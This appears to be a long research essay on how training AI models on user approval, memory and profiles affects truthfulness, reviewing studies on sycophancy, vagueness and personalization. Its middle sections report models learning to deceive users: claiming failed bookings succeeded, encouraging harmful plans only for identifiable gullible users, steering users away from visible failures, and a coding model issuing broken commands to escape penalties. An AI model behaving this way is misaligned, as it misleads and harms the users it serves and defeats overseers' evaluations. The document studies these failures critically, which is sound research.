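Human raters can also reward claims they cannot check. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Wen and colleagues showed in 2025 that models trained on human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it fabricated or cherry-picked. People approved of the answers more, but the share of correct answers barely changed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives time pressure as one reason raters may judge by superficial features, and recommends letting them answer "cannot judge". Length is one such feature. People choose longer answers more often than shorter ones, and training can greatly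 amplify a slight preference for them. Using a varied group of raters won't cancel a bias they all share.

El and Zou expect real audiences to do better than simulated ones, because people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications. A simple calculation shows how many such people a vote would need. Let a share $k$ of the audience recognize a fabricated claim and vote against it, and let a fraction $g$ of the rest prefer it to the honest version. The fabrication wins a majority only if

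$$(1-k)\,g > \tfrac12, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k < 1 - \frac{1}{2g}.$$

If 60% of the uninformed prefer the fabrication, it loses once one voter in six can recognize it. If 90% prefer it, it loses only once 44% of voters can recognize it. In a public vote, informed voters protect everyone else. An assistant that seeks each user's approval separately can be honest with the people who would notice and give the fabrication to the rest.

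### Vague messages that each listener can claim

The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1957 that political parties "are trying to be as ambiguous as possible" (quoted in Tiemann 2025, a study of how people vote under uncertainty). The same temptation to be vague exists on the town's website, where "road safety is complicated" might offend nobody. An accurate answer about the cameras is also cautious, but it gives the two figures, 10% and 8%, so it rules out some claims.

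Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, tested whether vagueness costs votes. They asked 1,001 American adults to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far the government should increase or cut services. The respondents then chose between a candidate who took one exact position on the scale and a candidate whose position covered three points, such as "decrease services" without saying how much. Half of the respondents saw the candidates labeled Democrat and Republican, and half saw them labeled only with letters.

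Across all matchups, the vague candidate won half the time on average. When voters were midway between the precise candidate's position and the middle of the vague candidate's range, 64% chose the vague candidate without party labels and 62% with them. But when the precise candidate's position was in the middle of the vague candidate's range, so precision was the main difference, only 32% chose the vague candidate without party labels and 50% with them.

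Tomz and Van Houweling also showed many respondents the same contest again with a precise candidate in place of the vague one. Being vague gained a candidate 0.8 percentage points without party labels, which could easily be due to chance, and 2.1 points with them. With labels, vague candidates gained 5.3 points among their own party and, on balance, lost nothing among the other party.

The reason seems to be that people read vague statements wishfully when they come from their own side. Respondents guessed that a vague candidate from their party stood 0.32 scale points closer to them than the middle of the stated range. They showed no clear bias about the other party's candidates or about candidates without a label. A vague statement can thus create a false belief without being false, though mainly in people who already trust the speaker. Whether an assistant's vague answers mislead users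 may depend largely on whether they think it is on their side.

In later experiments, vagueness did not always win voters over. *Clear as black and white* (Piston, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2018) found that vagueness raised support among non-black voters for white male candidates but not for black male candidates. *Medicare for All, Some, or None* (Simas, 2021) used Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care in the 2020 presidential primary and found that it gave her little or no advantage over two leading rivals. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Simas adds that it may have done more harm than good among Democratic primary voters. One would expect these voters, who shared Harris's party, to be the most likely to read their own views into her position.

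How much people care about the issue may explain such failures. *Too Important to Ignore* (2022) describes an experiment in which 1,869 Dutch adults used a limited number of credits to vote for or against six policies. Each extra vote on the same policy took more credits than the last, so people had to save their credits for the issues that mattered most to them. They then chose between fictional candidates from real parties. On each policy, a candidate agreed with them, disagreed with them or stayed vague.

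Let $G$, $D$ and $V$ be the chances that a voter picks a candidate who agrees, disagrees or is vague. If a share $a$ of the voters holds the majority view, siding with them earns $aG + (1-a)D$ on average, while vagueness earns $V$. Vagueness is the better strategy as long as

$$a < \frac{V - D}{G - D}.$$

This threshold was about 80% on issues that voters did not care about and about 55% on the issues they cared about most. In a town that splits 60–40 over speed cameras, a speaker who wants approval would therefore stay vague if residents were indifferent and take the majority's side if they cared a lot, and could do either without consulting the crash figures. For the actual Dutch electorate, vagueness was best on refugees, factory farming and a referendum on EU membership, while a clear position was best on the minimum wage and climate change.

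*On Political Ambiguity and Anti-Median Platforms* (Tolvanen, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that vagueness can also help candidates gain support, and even win, when their views differ from the median voter's.

AI training may reward vagueness more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges and found that the models favored vague answers and jargon considerably more than people did. The models and people favored agreeable answers about equally. Some of an assistant's vagueness may therefore come from errors in the reward model rather than from people's actual preferences.

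### A narrower version of premise 3

Supporters of premise 3 can reply that a mixed audience is only meant to limit lies about which its members disagree. This fits the newspaper model, where tailoring adds only the slant that comes from differences in belief. The reply also protects the conclusion, which only compares optimizing for individual approval with optimizing for aggregate approval. If 93% of teachers believe in learning styles, confirming the belief to each of them in private is no more truthful than announcing it to all of them.

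Even if this reply is right, most kinds of variety in an audience don't make its approval a better guide to truth, so a developer can't conclude that a popular answer is true because the people who liked it came from many countries and parties. And as in the newspaper model, some people would still get a more accurate answer from an assistant optimized for their approval alone. The 7% of British teachers who did not accept the learning-styles myth could get an accurate answer from such an assistant, whereas a single answer for the whole profession would repeat the myth to them too.

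Vagueness is harder to fit into the reply, because it works better when the audience disagrees. *Too Important to Ignore* cites research by Tolvanen, Tremewan and Wagner, who found that ambiguity succeeds more in more polarized societies. The divided audience that best deters an outright lie can therefore also give a speaker the strongest reason to be vague. The Dutch study observes that politicians take positions in public, so they can't be vague to one voter and clear to another. A private assistant can give each user a clear answer that takes that user's side. Such an answer isn't obviously worse for Ben in every case. He learns nothing from "Road safety is complicated", while from his private answer he at least learns that crashes fell almost as much on the other roads. But the private answer also gives him a new reason to be certain that the cameras do nothing, which the vague one doesn't.

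## Training an assistant on ratings from its own users

El and Zou trained their models on the votes of a crowd, so the training did not reward telling different people different things. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to study training on individual ratings, where each user rates only their own conversation. Companies have an obvious reason to train on such ratings, since users supply them for free.

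The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training. Each round went as follows:

1. The current model talks with many simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations.
2. A second language model plays the users and rates the assistant's messages from 1 to 10.
3. The sixteenth of conversations with the highest ratings count as thumbs-ups, and the sixteenth with the lowest count as thumbs-downs.
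4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from single good and bad examples, makes messages like the good ones more likely and messages like the bad ones less likely.

The updated model then begins the next round, until ratings stop rising. This is pooled private approval, because everyone's ratings adjust the same model.

### What the model learned in four settings

In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as gambling, theft or drug use, and give high ratings if the assistant supports what they want to do. One user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan "clever" and wrote, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

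In the political setting, users ask questions that reveal their views. The model already agreed with them a good deal before training, and afterward it agreed with even the most extreme opinions.

In the advice setting, simulated users are undecided about something risky, such as trying a cigarette or neglecting their medication. Whether they do it depends partly on the assistant's advice. Users who go ahead have a good experience and then rate the assistant more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, since the harmful choice always has a good outcome before the user gives a rating.

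The booking setting produced the plainest falsehoods. Users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool failed every time. They couldn't see the error, and tended to give low ratings when told about it. The model learned to report bookings it had not made. Sometimes it kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

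These habits appeared within a few rounds, and also in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. All of these models are weak by the standards of late 2026.

The false booking reports aren't tailored to individual users, since none of them can see the tool's error message. A public panel that read the conversation without that message would probably reward the lie too. The therapy setting is a better test of individual approval because users there can differ in what they reward.

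### When 2% of users are gameable

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad answers. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then mixed gameable users, who give positive feedback to harmful or false answers of a certain kind, with users who don't. The assistant read a memory profile before each conversation. Gameable users' profiles included traits such as being gullible or too dependent on the assistant, while the other profiles described independent people.

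Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged those users' harmful plans and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. It gave opposite advice to two users whose profiles differed only in the traits that made one of them gameable.

A short calculation shows how much recognition matters. Suppose a harmful answer gains $G$ points of approval from a gameable user and loses $L$ points from anyone else. If the model has to treat everybody alike, the harmful answer pays only when

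$$0.02\,G > 0.98\,L, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad G > 49L.$$

If the model can recognize gameable users, any positive $G$ is enough.

The 2% of users who were gameable may also have had a disproportionate influence on training. If the top sixteenth of conversations was selected from all users' conversations pooled, as the published algorithm implies, gameable users could have supplied up to 32% of the thumbs-ups. Real feedback could be similarly lopsided, because few people leave any.

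Williams and colleagues tested whether the word "gullible" was too obvious a clue to which users were gameable, using equal numbers of gameable and other users. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and it did so faster than with the original traits, possibly because the word "gullible" prompts a safety-trained model to be careful. A cue that predicts the rating is therefore enough for the model to target gameable users, even if the cue has nothing to do with vulnerability.

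In another version, there was no profile and both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Such a weak cue is much less useful when gameable users are rare. If the model picked out 75% of gameable users and 20% of everyone else in a population where 2% are gameable, only about 7% of the people it picked would be gameable, and the harmful answer would produce a net gain only if $G$ were more than 13 times $L$. The result with 2% therefore probably depended on a profile that identified the user as gameable.

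The grading may have slightly exaggerated the difference between the groups. In milder cases, such as overspending, the grading model counted encouragement as harmful only if it also detected that the user was gullible.

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the 2% result. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from newer models, but their targeting of people resulted from an instruction rather than from training on ratings. The researchers recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended to a customer, then gave the model a hidden business goal of selling the other one. For instance, an airline's assistant had to promote a \$150 voucher over a \$420 refund. The customer said either "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or that money was not an issue.

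Twelve models used customers' distress or money trouble as an argument for the company's option. Across the nine open models, a plainly stated goal raised this kind of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. But the models exploited customers' lack of knowledge slightly less than their knowledge, so they didn't simply target whoever seemed weakest. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies. Many recent models can evidently fit an argument to a person's weakness, but it is still unknown whether ordinary user ratings would train them to do so.

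### Tests and safeguards

Sycophancy tests might not catch such a model before release. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two tests from Sharma and colleagues (2023). One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. The other checks whether it praises a poem, argument or math solution more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. Training often hardly changed the scores, even when all the users were gameable. When 2% were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

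The tests contain no failed bookings and no profiles of gameable users, so they gave the models little opportunity to misbehave. The bad behavior did extend beyond the training tasks. The model trained in the advice setting also lied consistently about bookings, which it had not been trained on.

Mixing standard safety examples into each round did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the test scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the model safer than it was.

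The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This helped in some settings, but no version of the filter was best in all of them. In the therapy and political settings, it caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behavior from borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter often missed this, although the researchers had explained in its instructions that users couldn't see the tool and that hiding an error was deceptive.

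A filter of this kind works somewhat like a second reader who gains nothing from the flattery, but it can protect the user only from what it detects.

Reading the model's reasoning might not help much either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it often showed that it was willing to mislead them for their supposed benefit.

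### Judges the model can't identify

Paid annotators can also be manipulated, but as Williams and colleagues point out, a model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on average across annotators, like the invented silicone in El and Zou's sales pitch. When users give the ratings, the conversation and profile also contain information about the rater, so the model can learn a different trick for each kind of person.

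The contrast depends on anonymity more than on payment. An annotator who holds the conversation and then rates it also reveals something about themselves, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Anonymity doesn't stop a model from learning to agree with whoever wrote the prompt if annotators reward that. Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't stop it either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges, and it showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement when the judges' instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony than when they played those values down.

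Williams and colleagues predict, but did not test, that giving each user a separate set of model weights would make the problem worse. This seems right for gameable users, since each one's model would be trained only on that user's ratings. For other users, separate weights might help. In the version without profiles, 20% of conversations with non-gameable users were harmful because the model misidentified them. Training a model only on one such user's ratings would remove the cause of that error.

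### Ratings from real users

Meta's experiment with heart reactions, described earlier, pooled real users' approval into one reward model. Hearts became more common, but other measures got worse. Han and colleagues report that the helpfulness score, which came from a model trained to predict annotators' preferences, fell by 4% when hearts had the lower weight and by 16% when they had the higher one.

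The assistant also learned to say goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart as they say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. With the higher weight, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the most heavily optimized model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

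A different team at Meta had similar trouble with the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict users' reactions, including thumbs-ups and whether the user would continue the conversation, but concluded that these models were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, and the team compares the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. Users also often skipped the rating when the assistant asked a clarifying question, so the models scored long answers above questions.

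The team kept trained annotators' preferences as its main reward and used the predicted reactions only to help choose examples for the assistant to imitate. Even the main reward could be misleading. The reward model scored one new version higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in live tests a measure of how much people used the product fell by 2.9%.

Coding assistants are a more favorable case, because a programmer soon finds out whether the code works. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the maker of the coding tool Cursor turned users' responses into rewards and released a new version of its model as often as every five hours. Users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits, and the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

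The coding model still found ways to avoid bad ratings. The company had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. At one point it also put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Like the booking assistant that talked people out of their trips, it had learned to avoid situations where a user could see it fail. The company fixed the coding model's reward each time, and Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving of such tricks than a simulation is. That is plausible for code that fails to run, but less so for a private answer about speed cameras.

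Models in all three products learned to exploit real user feedback, mostly through crude habits they used with people in general rather than falsehoods aimed at particular users. But none of these accounts reports a test for such targeting. They mostly compare averages over many conversations, and those averages could easily hide a model that misled 2% of users and served the rest well.

### Rewards fitted to one person

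Some newer methods base the reward on how well an answer suits the individual user. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), for example, uses "verifiable rewards" that favor answers fitting the user's current persona and preferences and treat answers that contradict them as failures. The effect on truthfulness presumably depends on what counts as a preference. A taste for short answers is harmless, but rewarding a model for satisfying a user's wish to hear that speed cameras are useless could make it less truthful.

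Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, made perhaps the closest comparison so far between individual and general rewards. They had a language model write a persona for each user, based on real people's conversations with ChatGPT. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then generated 64 answers to each request, and a reward model scored them with the persona as part of its input. Training made Llama more likely to give answers like the highest-scoring one and less likely to give answers like the lowest. They trained a second model on the same requests, but its reward model was not given the personas.

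An AI judge compared both models' answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The model with personal rewards won 61.0% of comparisons on fit with the user's persona and 46.8% on following instructions, while the other model won 52.7% and 43.3%. The two did about equally well on two general tests of answer quality, so this kind of personalization had no obvious downside, whereas another study found a "personalization tax" in reasoning and safety.

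The most common preferences in the personas were about expertise, length, tone and structure, which don't change the facts in an answer. One example user liked numbers and concrete evidence, and rewarding a model for pleasing that user might well make its answers more truthful. The rewards were also based on a model's estimate of what each user would like, not on the users' own ratings.

Jin and colleagues did not report factual accuracy for these two models. They did test reasoning with another method, in which simulated users pointed out where a math solution went wrong without giving the right answer. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. User feedback can therefore improve accuracy when it identifies errors, which a thumbs-up usually doesn't do.

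### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have trained the same model once for individual users' approval and once for a group's approval of a shared message, then compared the accuracy of the results. Jin and colleagues varied whether the reward was personal, but each answer still went to one user. Williams and colleagues varied the users but never had a mixed group judge the same answer.

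A good experiment would separate what the assistant knows about the reader from who rates the answer, since private chats with memory change both at once:

| | The reader rates the answer | A mixed panel rates the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **No profile** | Private chat with a stranger | The town's website |
| **Reader's profile** | Private chat with memory | Tailored answer, public judgment |

The four versions would need the same starting model, questions, number of ratings and strength of optimization. To measure slant, the researchers would also need to know what the evidence supports on each question. Some questions should divide the raters, as speed cameras divide the town. Others should involve a mistake that nearly all raters share, such as the belief in learning styles. A fifth version with separate weights for each user could test the prediction by Williams and colleagues.

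If the argument from private audiences is right, the private chat with memory should produce the most slant on divisive questions but make little difference on mistakes that users share. The tailored answers that a panel judges might give the most useful result, because if they were as accurate as the website's, a company could keep its memory feature and change only whose ratings it trains on.

Williams and colleagues have published their code, so it should be fairly easy to compare individual ratings with panel ratings in simulation. In the therapy setting, a hundred simulated people, two of them gameable, could rate each answer. Harmful advice should then become rare, because the other 98 would normally mark it down. In the booking setting, the panel should make no difference unless its members can see the tool's error message. But designers decide what simulated raters like, so measuring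 the size of the difference would require ratings from real people.

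## What memory and user profiles do to an assistant's answers

A company could collect all its ratings from a mixed panel and still let the assistant read a profile of each user before it answers. Several teams have tested the effect of such information by asking the same model the same question with and without it. The model isn't retrained between the two versions, so any difference in its answers comes from what it reads. However, the models had already learned from human approval, and a model with different training might use a profile differently.

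An assistant's information about a user can take three forms. Raw chat history is the full text of earlier conversations, including the assistant's own replies. A memory profile keeps only a few facts from those conversations. Inferred traits are a model's guesses, from either source, about things the user may never have said, such as their politics or personality. If Ben once complained about a speeding fine and the assistant explained how cameras affect crashes, his chat history contains both the complaint and the explanation, but his profile might contain only "dislikes speed cameras".

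### Real users' chats and profiles

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 38 American college students spent two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they would normally ask an AI, an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts that ended with a question like "Was I wrong?", adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a participant's chat history, and with a memory profile extracted from that history. GPT-4o classified a reply as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

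| | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with chat history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Gemini sided with the user in 30% of its replies without a memory profile and in roughly 75% with one. The paper reports this increase as "+45%", but the figure means percentage points because it comes from a linear regression on a yes-or-no outcome.

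It is less clear that the models were responding to the particular person. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and the researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts in the profile. How well a model could guess a participant's personality made no significant difference. Unrelated conversations about facts and writing, with no personal details, also raised agreement by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For the first two models, the participants' own chats had about the same effect. The conflicts had nothing to do with the participants' lives, so a model could not have learned from a profile what the participant thought about them. The results are good evidence that a profile can make a model side with the user, but weaker evidence that the model uses the profile to infer the user's opinion.

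A second test in the same study comes closer to Ana and Ben's situation. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Participants saw an answer based on their chat history next to one without it and rated on a four-point scale how close each was to their own views. On average, the history made no significant difference, but it brought the answers closer to the views of participants whose politics the model had guessed correctly. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini when the model's guess was very accurate than when it could infer nothing.

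We would expect this from the speed-camera arithmetic, since an assistant can't take Ben's side until it can tell which side he is on. The effect is modest, and it doesn't necessarily make the answers less truthful. Many policies would be a fair answer to the question, and picking one that a conservative student likes doesn't mislead anyone about the facts. The researchers did not test political answers with memory profiles, which had the larger effect on personal advice.

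### Somebody else's profile

Bhattacharjee and colleagues included the control that the first of these tests lacked. They generated 3,298 messages from 953 invented personas, each message designed to draw unwarranted agreement. They placed different text before the messages, had fourteen models answer them, and checked the answers with the grader from their work on preference data.

| Text before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
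|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the persona | +6.97 |
| Profile of a different persona | +0.35 |
| Long conversation about math, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Long conversation with personal content, from the same or another persona | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Matching profile, then the math and science conversation | +2.42 |
| Matching profile, then the persona's own conversation | +3.53 |

On its own, the increase in the first row could have two explanations. The model might be tailoring its answer to the person it has just read about, or any description of a person might make a model more accommodating, perhaps because it makes the exchange seem more personal. In the second case, swapping Ana's profile for Ben's would leave the assistant just as agreeable. To test this, the researchers replaced each profile with that of a persona who differed as much as possible in age, gender, occupation,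 politics and ethnicity. Nearly the whole effect disappeared, and the remaining 0.35 points could easily be due to chance. So the matching profile worked because it fitted the user's message, which is the kind of tailoring that premise 4 describes.

Conversations had a different effect. Subtracting the reported figures implies that a persona's own conversation raised inappropriate agreement by about 1.7 points. That is the bottom of the range in the table, so another persona's conversation raised it at least as much. The increase stayed within that range even when only about a tenth of the text was personal. Length can't be the cause, because an equally long conversation about math and science made the models slightly less agreeable. Personal chat seems to make models more agreeable, whoever it is about. A company that deleted its users' profiles would still have this problem in any long,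 friendly conversation.

The profile also had a weaker effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. It added 3.87 points when the conversation was about math and science, and 1.82 when the conversation was the persona's own. The persona's conversation may already have contained much of the information in the profile.

All 14 models agreed more with a matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was almost identical for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims. The user's attitude had nearly three times the effect of a matching profile. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. The defensive wording of Ben's question may therefore influence the answer more than anything the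 assistant remembers about him.

The 7-point increase is also probably larger than a typical user would experience. The researchers wrote each message to suit its persona and placed a short profile right before the message. Most facts in a real profile are unrelated to the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the experiment a stress test for this reason.

### Why a few notes can do more harm than the whole conversation

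One might expect a short profile to influence a model less than a full transcript does. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found the opposite. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception and an assistant responds, and then had a model answer a related multiple-choice question in a new chat. The model saw either the full earlier conversation or only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems, called Mem0, MemOS and Zep, had extracted from it. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the answer that the user's misconception favored. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

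| | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 notes | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS notes | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep notes | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Mem0's notes averaged 47 tokens, or a sentence or two. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 40.2% of its correct moral answers, compared with 1.6% when it had the full conversation. The open model Kimi K2.5 reversed 69.8% with the notes.

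The main reason seems to be that the notes keep the user's belief but leave out the correction, as Ben's profile did with his dislike of speed cameras. The assistant then bases its next answer on the belief alone.

Bensal and colleagues tested this explanation by having the assistant challenge the user's moral view in the first conversation instead of supporting it. The later error rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When the user also admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. A correction survives in these notes if the user repeats it, but the people who most need correcting are the least likely to do so.

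Lost detail could also have explained the errors, since any short version of a conversation leaves something out. To test this, the researchers replaced the notes with summaries of many different lengths. The summaries led to about half as many errors as the notes, and shorter ones were not consistently worse than longer ones. The errors therefore seem to depend more on what the notes leave out than on how much. Presentation also has some effect, since putting the full conversation into the prompt that normally introduces memories raised the error rate on moral questions from 12.6% to 21.4%.

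The large effects on moral questions are harder to interpret than the small ones on science. The moral questions have accepted answers, since they came from a dataset of dilemmas on which most people agree. But a model that reads "the user puts loyalty to friends above everything" may treat it as a request to judge by the user's values, as a polite human adviser might. On science and medicine, where the notes can't be read that way, they changed only about 2 or 3 more answers per hundred than the full conversation did.

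Memories also corrected mistakes when the user had been right in the first conversation. Notes from the three systems corrected 38 to 43% of the science answers the model had initially gotten wrong, and 72 to 87% of the moral ones. For science, giving the model the full conversation instead worked about as well. With memory, a model's answers move toward what the user believes, whether or not the user is right. This would help an expert who knows more than the assistant, and hurt a user who is mistaken.

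### Effects on tone

An assistant that reads a user's profile might change how it speaks to the user, what it emphasizes, or what it states as fact. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tried to measure these changes separately in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. Their results are the strongest evidence against the idea that personalization simply makes models more sycophantic.

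The study added a random persona to each question, with details such as age, job, education and personality. A judge model then compared nine models' answers with and without the persona. In the table, 50% means the persona made no difference.

| Share of comparisons in which the personalized answer showed more of this | Personal advice | Who was at fault in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
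| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of the user's view of the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |

Answers became warmer and more tentative in both settings, though not in every model. In personal advice, three of the nine models showed no significant increase in validation. But personalized advice was much less likely to accept the problem as the user had described it. When the question was who was at fault, adding a persona did not change how likely answers were to accept the user's view or how much they blamed the user.

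Personalization made the models less independent in debates. Each model responded to a user who strongly disagreed with an argument the model had supposedly just made. In 72.6% of comparisons, the answer with a persona was more open to the user's position than the answer without one. When the researchers repeated this test on one model with neutral text in place of the persona, the figure was exactly 50%, so the extra text alone had no effect. With a bare list of demographic facts, the figure was 83.5%.

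Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the model's role. As an adviser, it uses personal details to diagnose the problem, and as a peer in a debate, it uses them to find common ground. But a model can become more open to someone's view without giving up its own. In ten-round debates between two copies of one model, a persona alone did not significantly increase how often the defending copy changed sides. It changed sides more often only when its opponent also argued from invented personal experience.

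The better result for advice is not conclusive evidence in favor of profiles, because the personas were random and contained no opinion on the question for the model to agree with. They resemble the mismatched profiles in the 14-model experiment, which did not increase agreement either. This may also explain why personas left the models' judgments about blame unchanged here, while memory profiles in the study of 38 students greatly increased side-taking on similar Reddit conflicts. Unlike the random personas, those profiles came with an instruction to personalize.

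Rejecting the user's description of a problem doesn't always make an answer more truthful, either. The models often did so by attributing the problem to the user's traits. If someone with "anxious" in their profile asks how to deal with an unfair boss, the model may say that their anxiety is the real issue. That answer isn't sycophantic, but it could easily be wrong.

### Effects on framing

Profiles that do state an opinion have a much larger effect. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models a user profile, retrieved memories, both or neither. They report an average degradation of 61.7% in "sycophantic bias" when models had both, which does not mean that 61.7% of answers were false.

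The score measures neutrality on questions of judgment. For example, one user finds German idealist philosophy deliberately obscure and asks how to evaluate Hegel. A judge model rates the answer from 1 (heavily slanted toward the user's preference) to 5 (as balanced as a general answer), and the researchers convert this rating to a scale from 0 to 100. The average score was 86.9 without any information about the user and 25.3 with the user's profile and memories, a drop of 61.7 points, or 71%.

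The score is a noisy measure of slant. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only about 50 when given no information about the user, and so no preference to follow. Some of what the judge counted as slant was probably ordinary variation between answers.

A second test gives clearer evidence of the cause. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile and asked the same question again, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side. The model was changing its assessment to match the profile, not softening a settled one for each reader. With an opinion in the profile, an assistant can fit its assessment of Hegel to the user's view, as it did with speed cameras in Ana's and Ben's private chats.

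Personalized answers do not necessarily please users more. Annotators rated the usefulness of these answers at 3.9 out of 5 without any context, 4.1 with a profile, and 3.8 with a profile and memories, so rated usefulness barely changed while neutrality fell by around 60 points. But the annotators were judging answers written for someone else, and the person who dislikes Hegel might have been more pleased.

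Profiles also led models to leave out useful suggestions. Wang and colleagues collected all the suggestions that models gave to open requests for advice, then marked which would be useful to each persona. The share of useful suggestions that an answer included fell from 81.3% to 39.6% when the model had a profile and memories. When asked about common kinds of side income, models steered women toward selling crafts and people in poor health away from consulting. These users had asked for the common options and got a selection based on stereotypes, although a shorter list can help a reader in other cases.

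### Effects on facts

Factual accuracy fell far less in several of these tests. Wang and colleagues rewrote questions from standard tests of math, common sense and general knowledge to sound like a user's own, and adding a profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3%. Kelley and Riedl found no systematic effect of user personas on factual questions. Their models abandoned correct answers when the user challenged them, but information about the user had no consistent effect on this.

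*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result. On its 1,700 questions, based on the long chat histories of 20 people, models with memory scored 26.2 to 61.1% lower overall than the same models without it. The overall score again measures something broader than truthfulness. More than half of the questions test whether a model repeats itself, and another quarter test whether it brings up personal details for no reason.

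But 100 of the questions contain a factual error related to the user's profile, and the benchmark separately scores how well models resist these errors. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 without memory and between 37.8 and 44.4 with the four memory methods tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 88.6 to between 55.8 and 62.0. Models also tended to confirm events from the user's past that had never happened. Many did so even when they had no memory to check, and memory made it worse.

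The results probably differ because the right answers to the rewritten test questions had nothing to do with the user, whereas the error in Hu and colleagues' questions was tied to something the user cared about, so correcting it meant contradicting them on that subject. The choice of model also matters. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-4o-mini was also the most easily swayed of the 14 models in the experiment with matching profiles. By contrast, notes about a user's misconceptions changed only a few percent of GPT-5.2's science answers.

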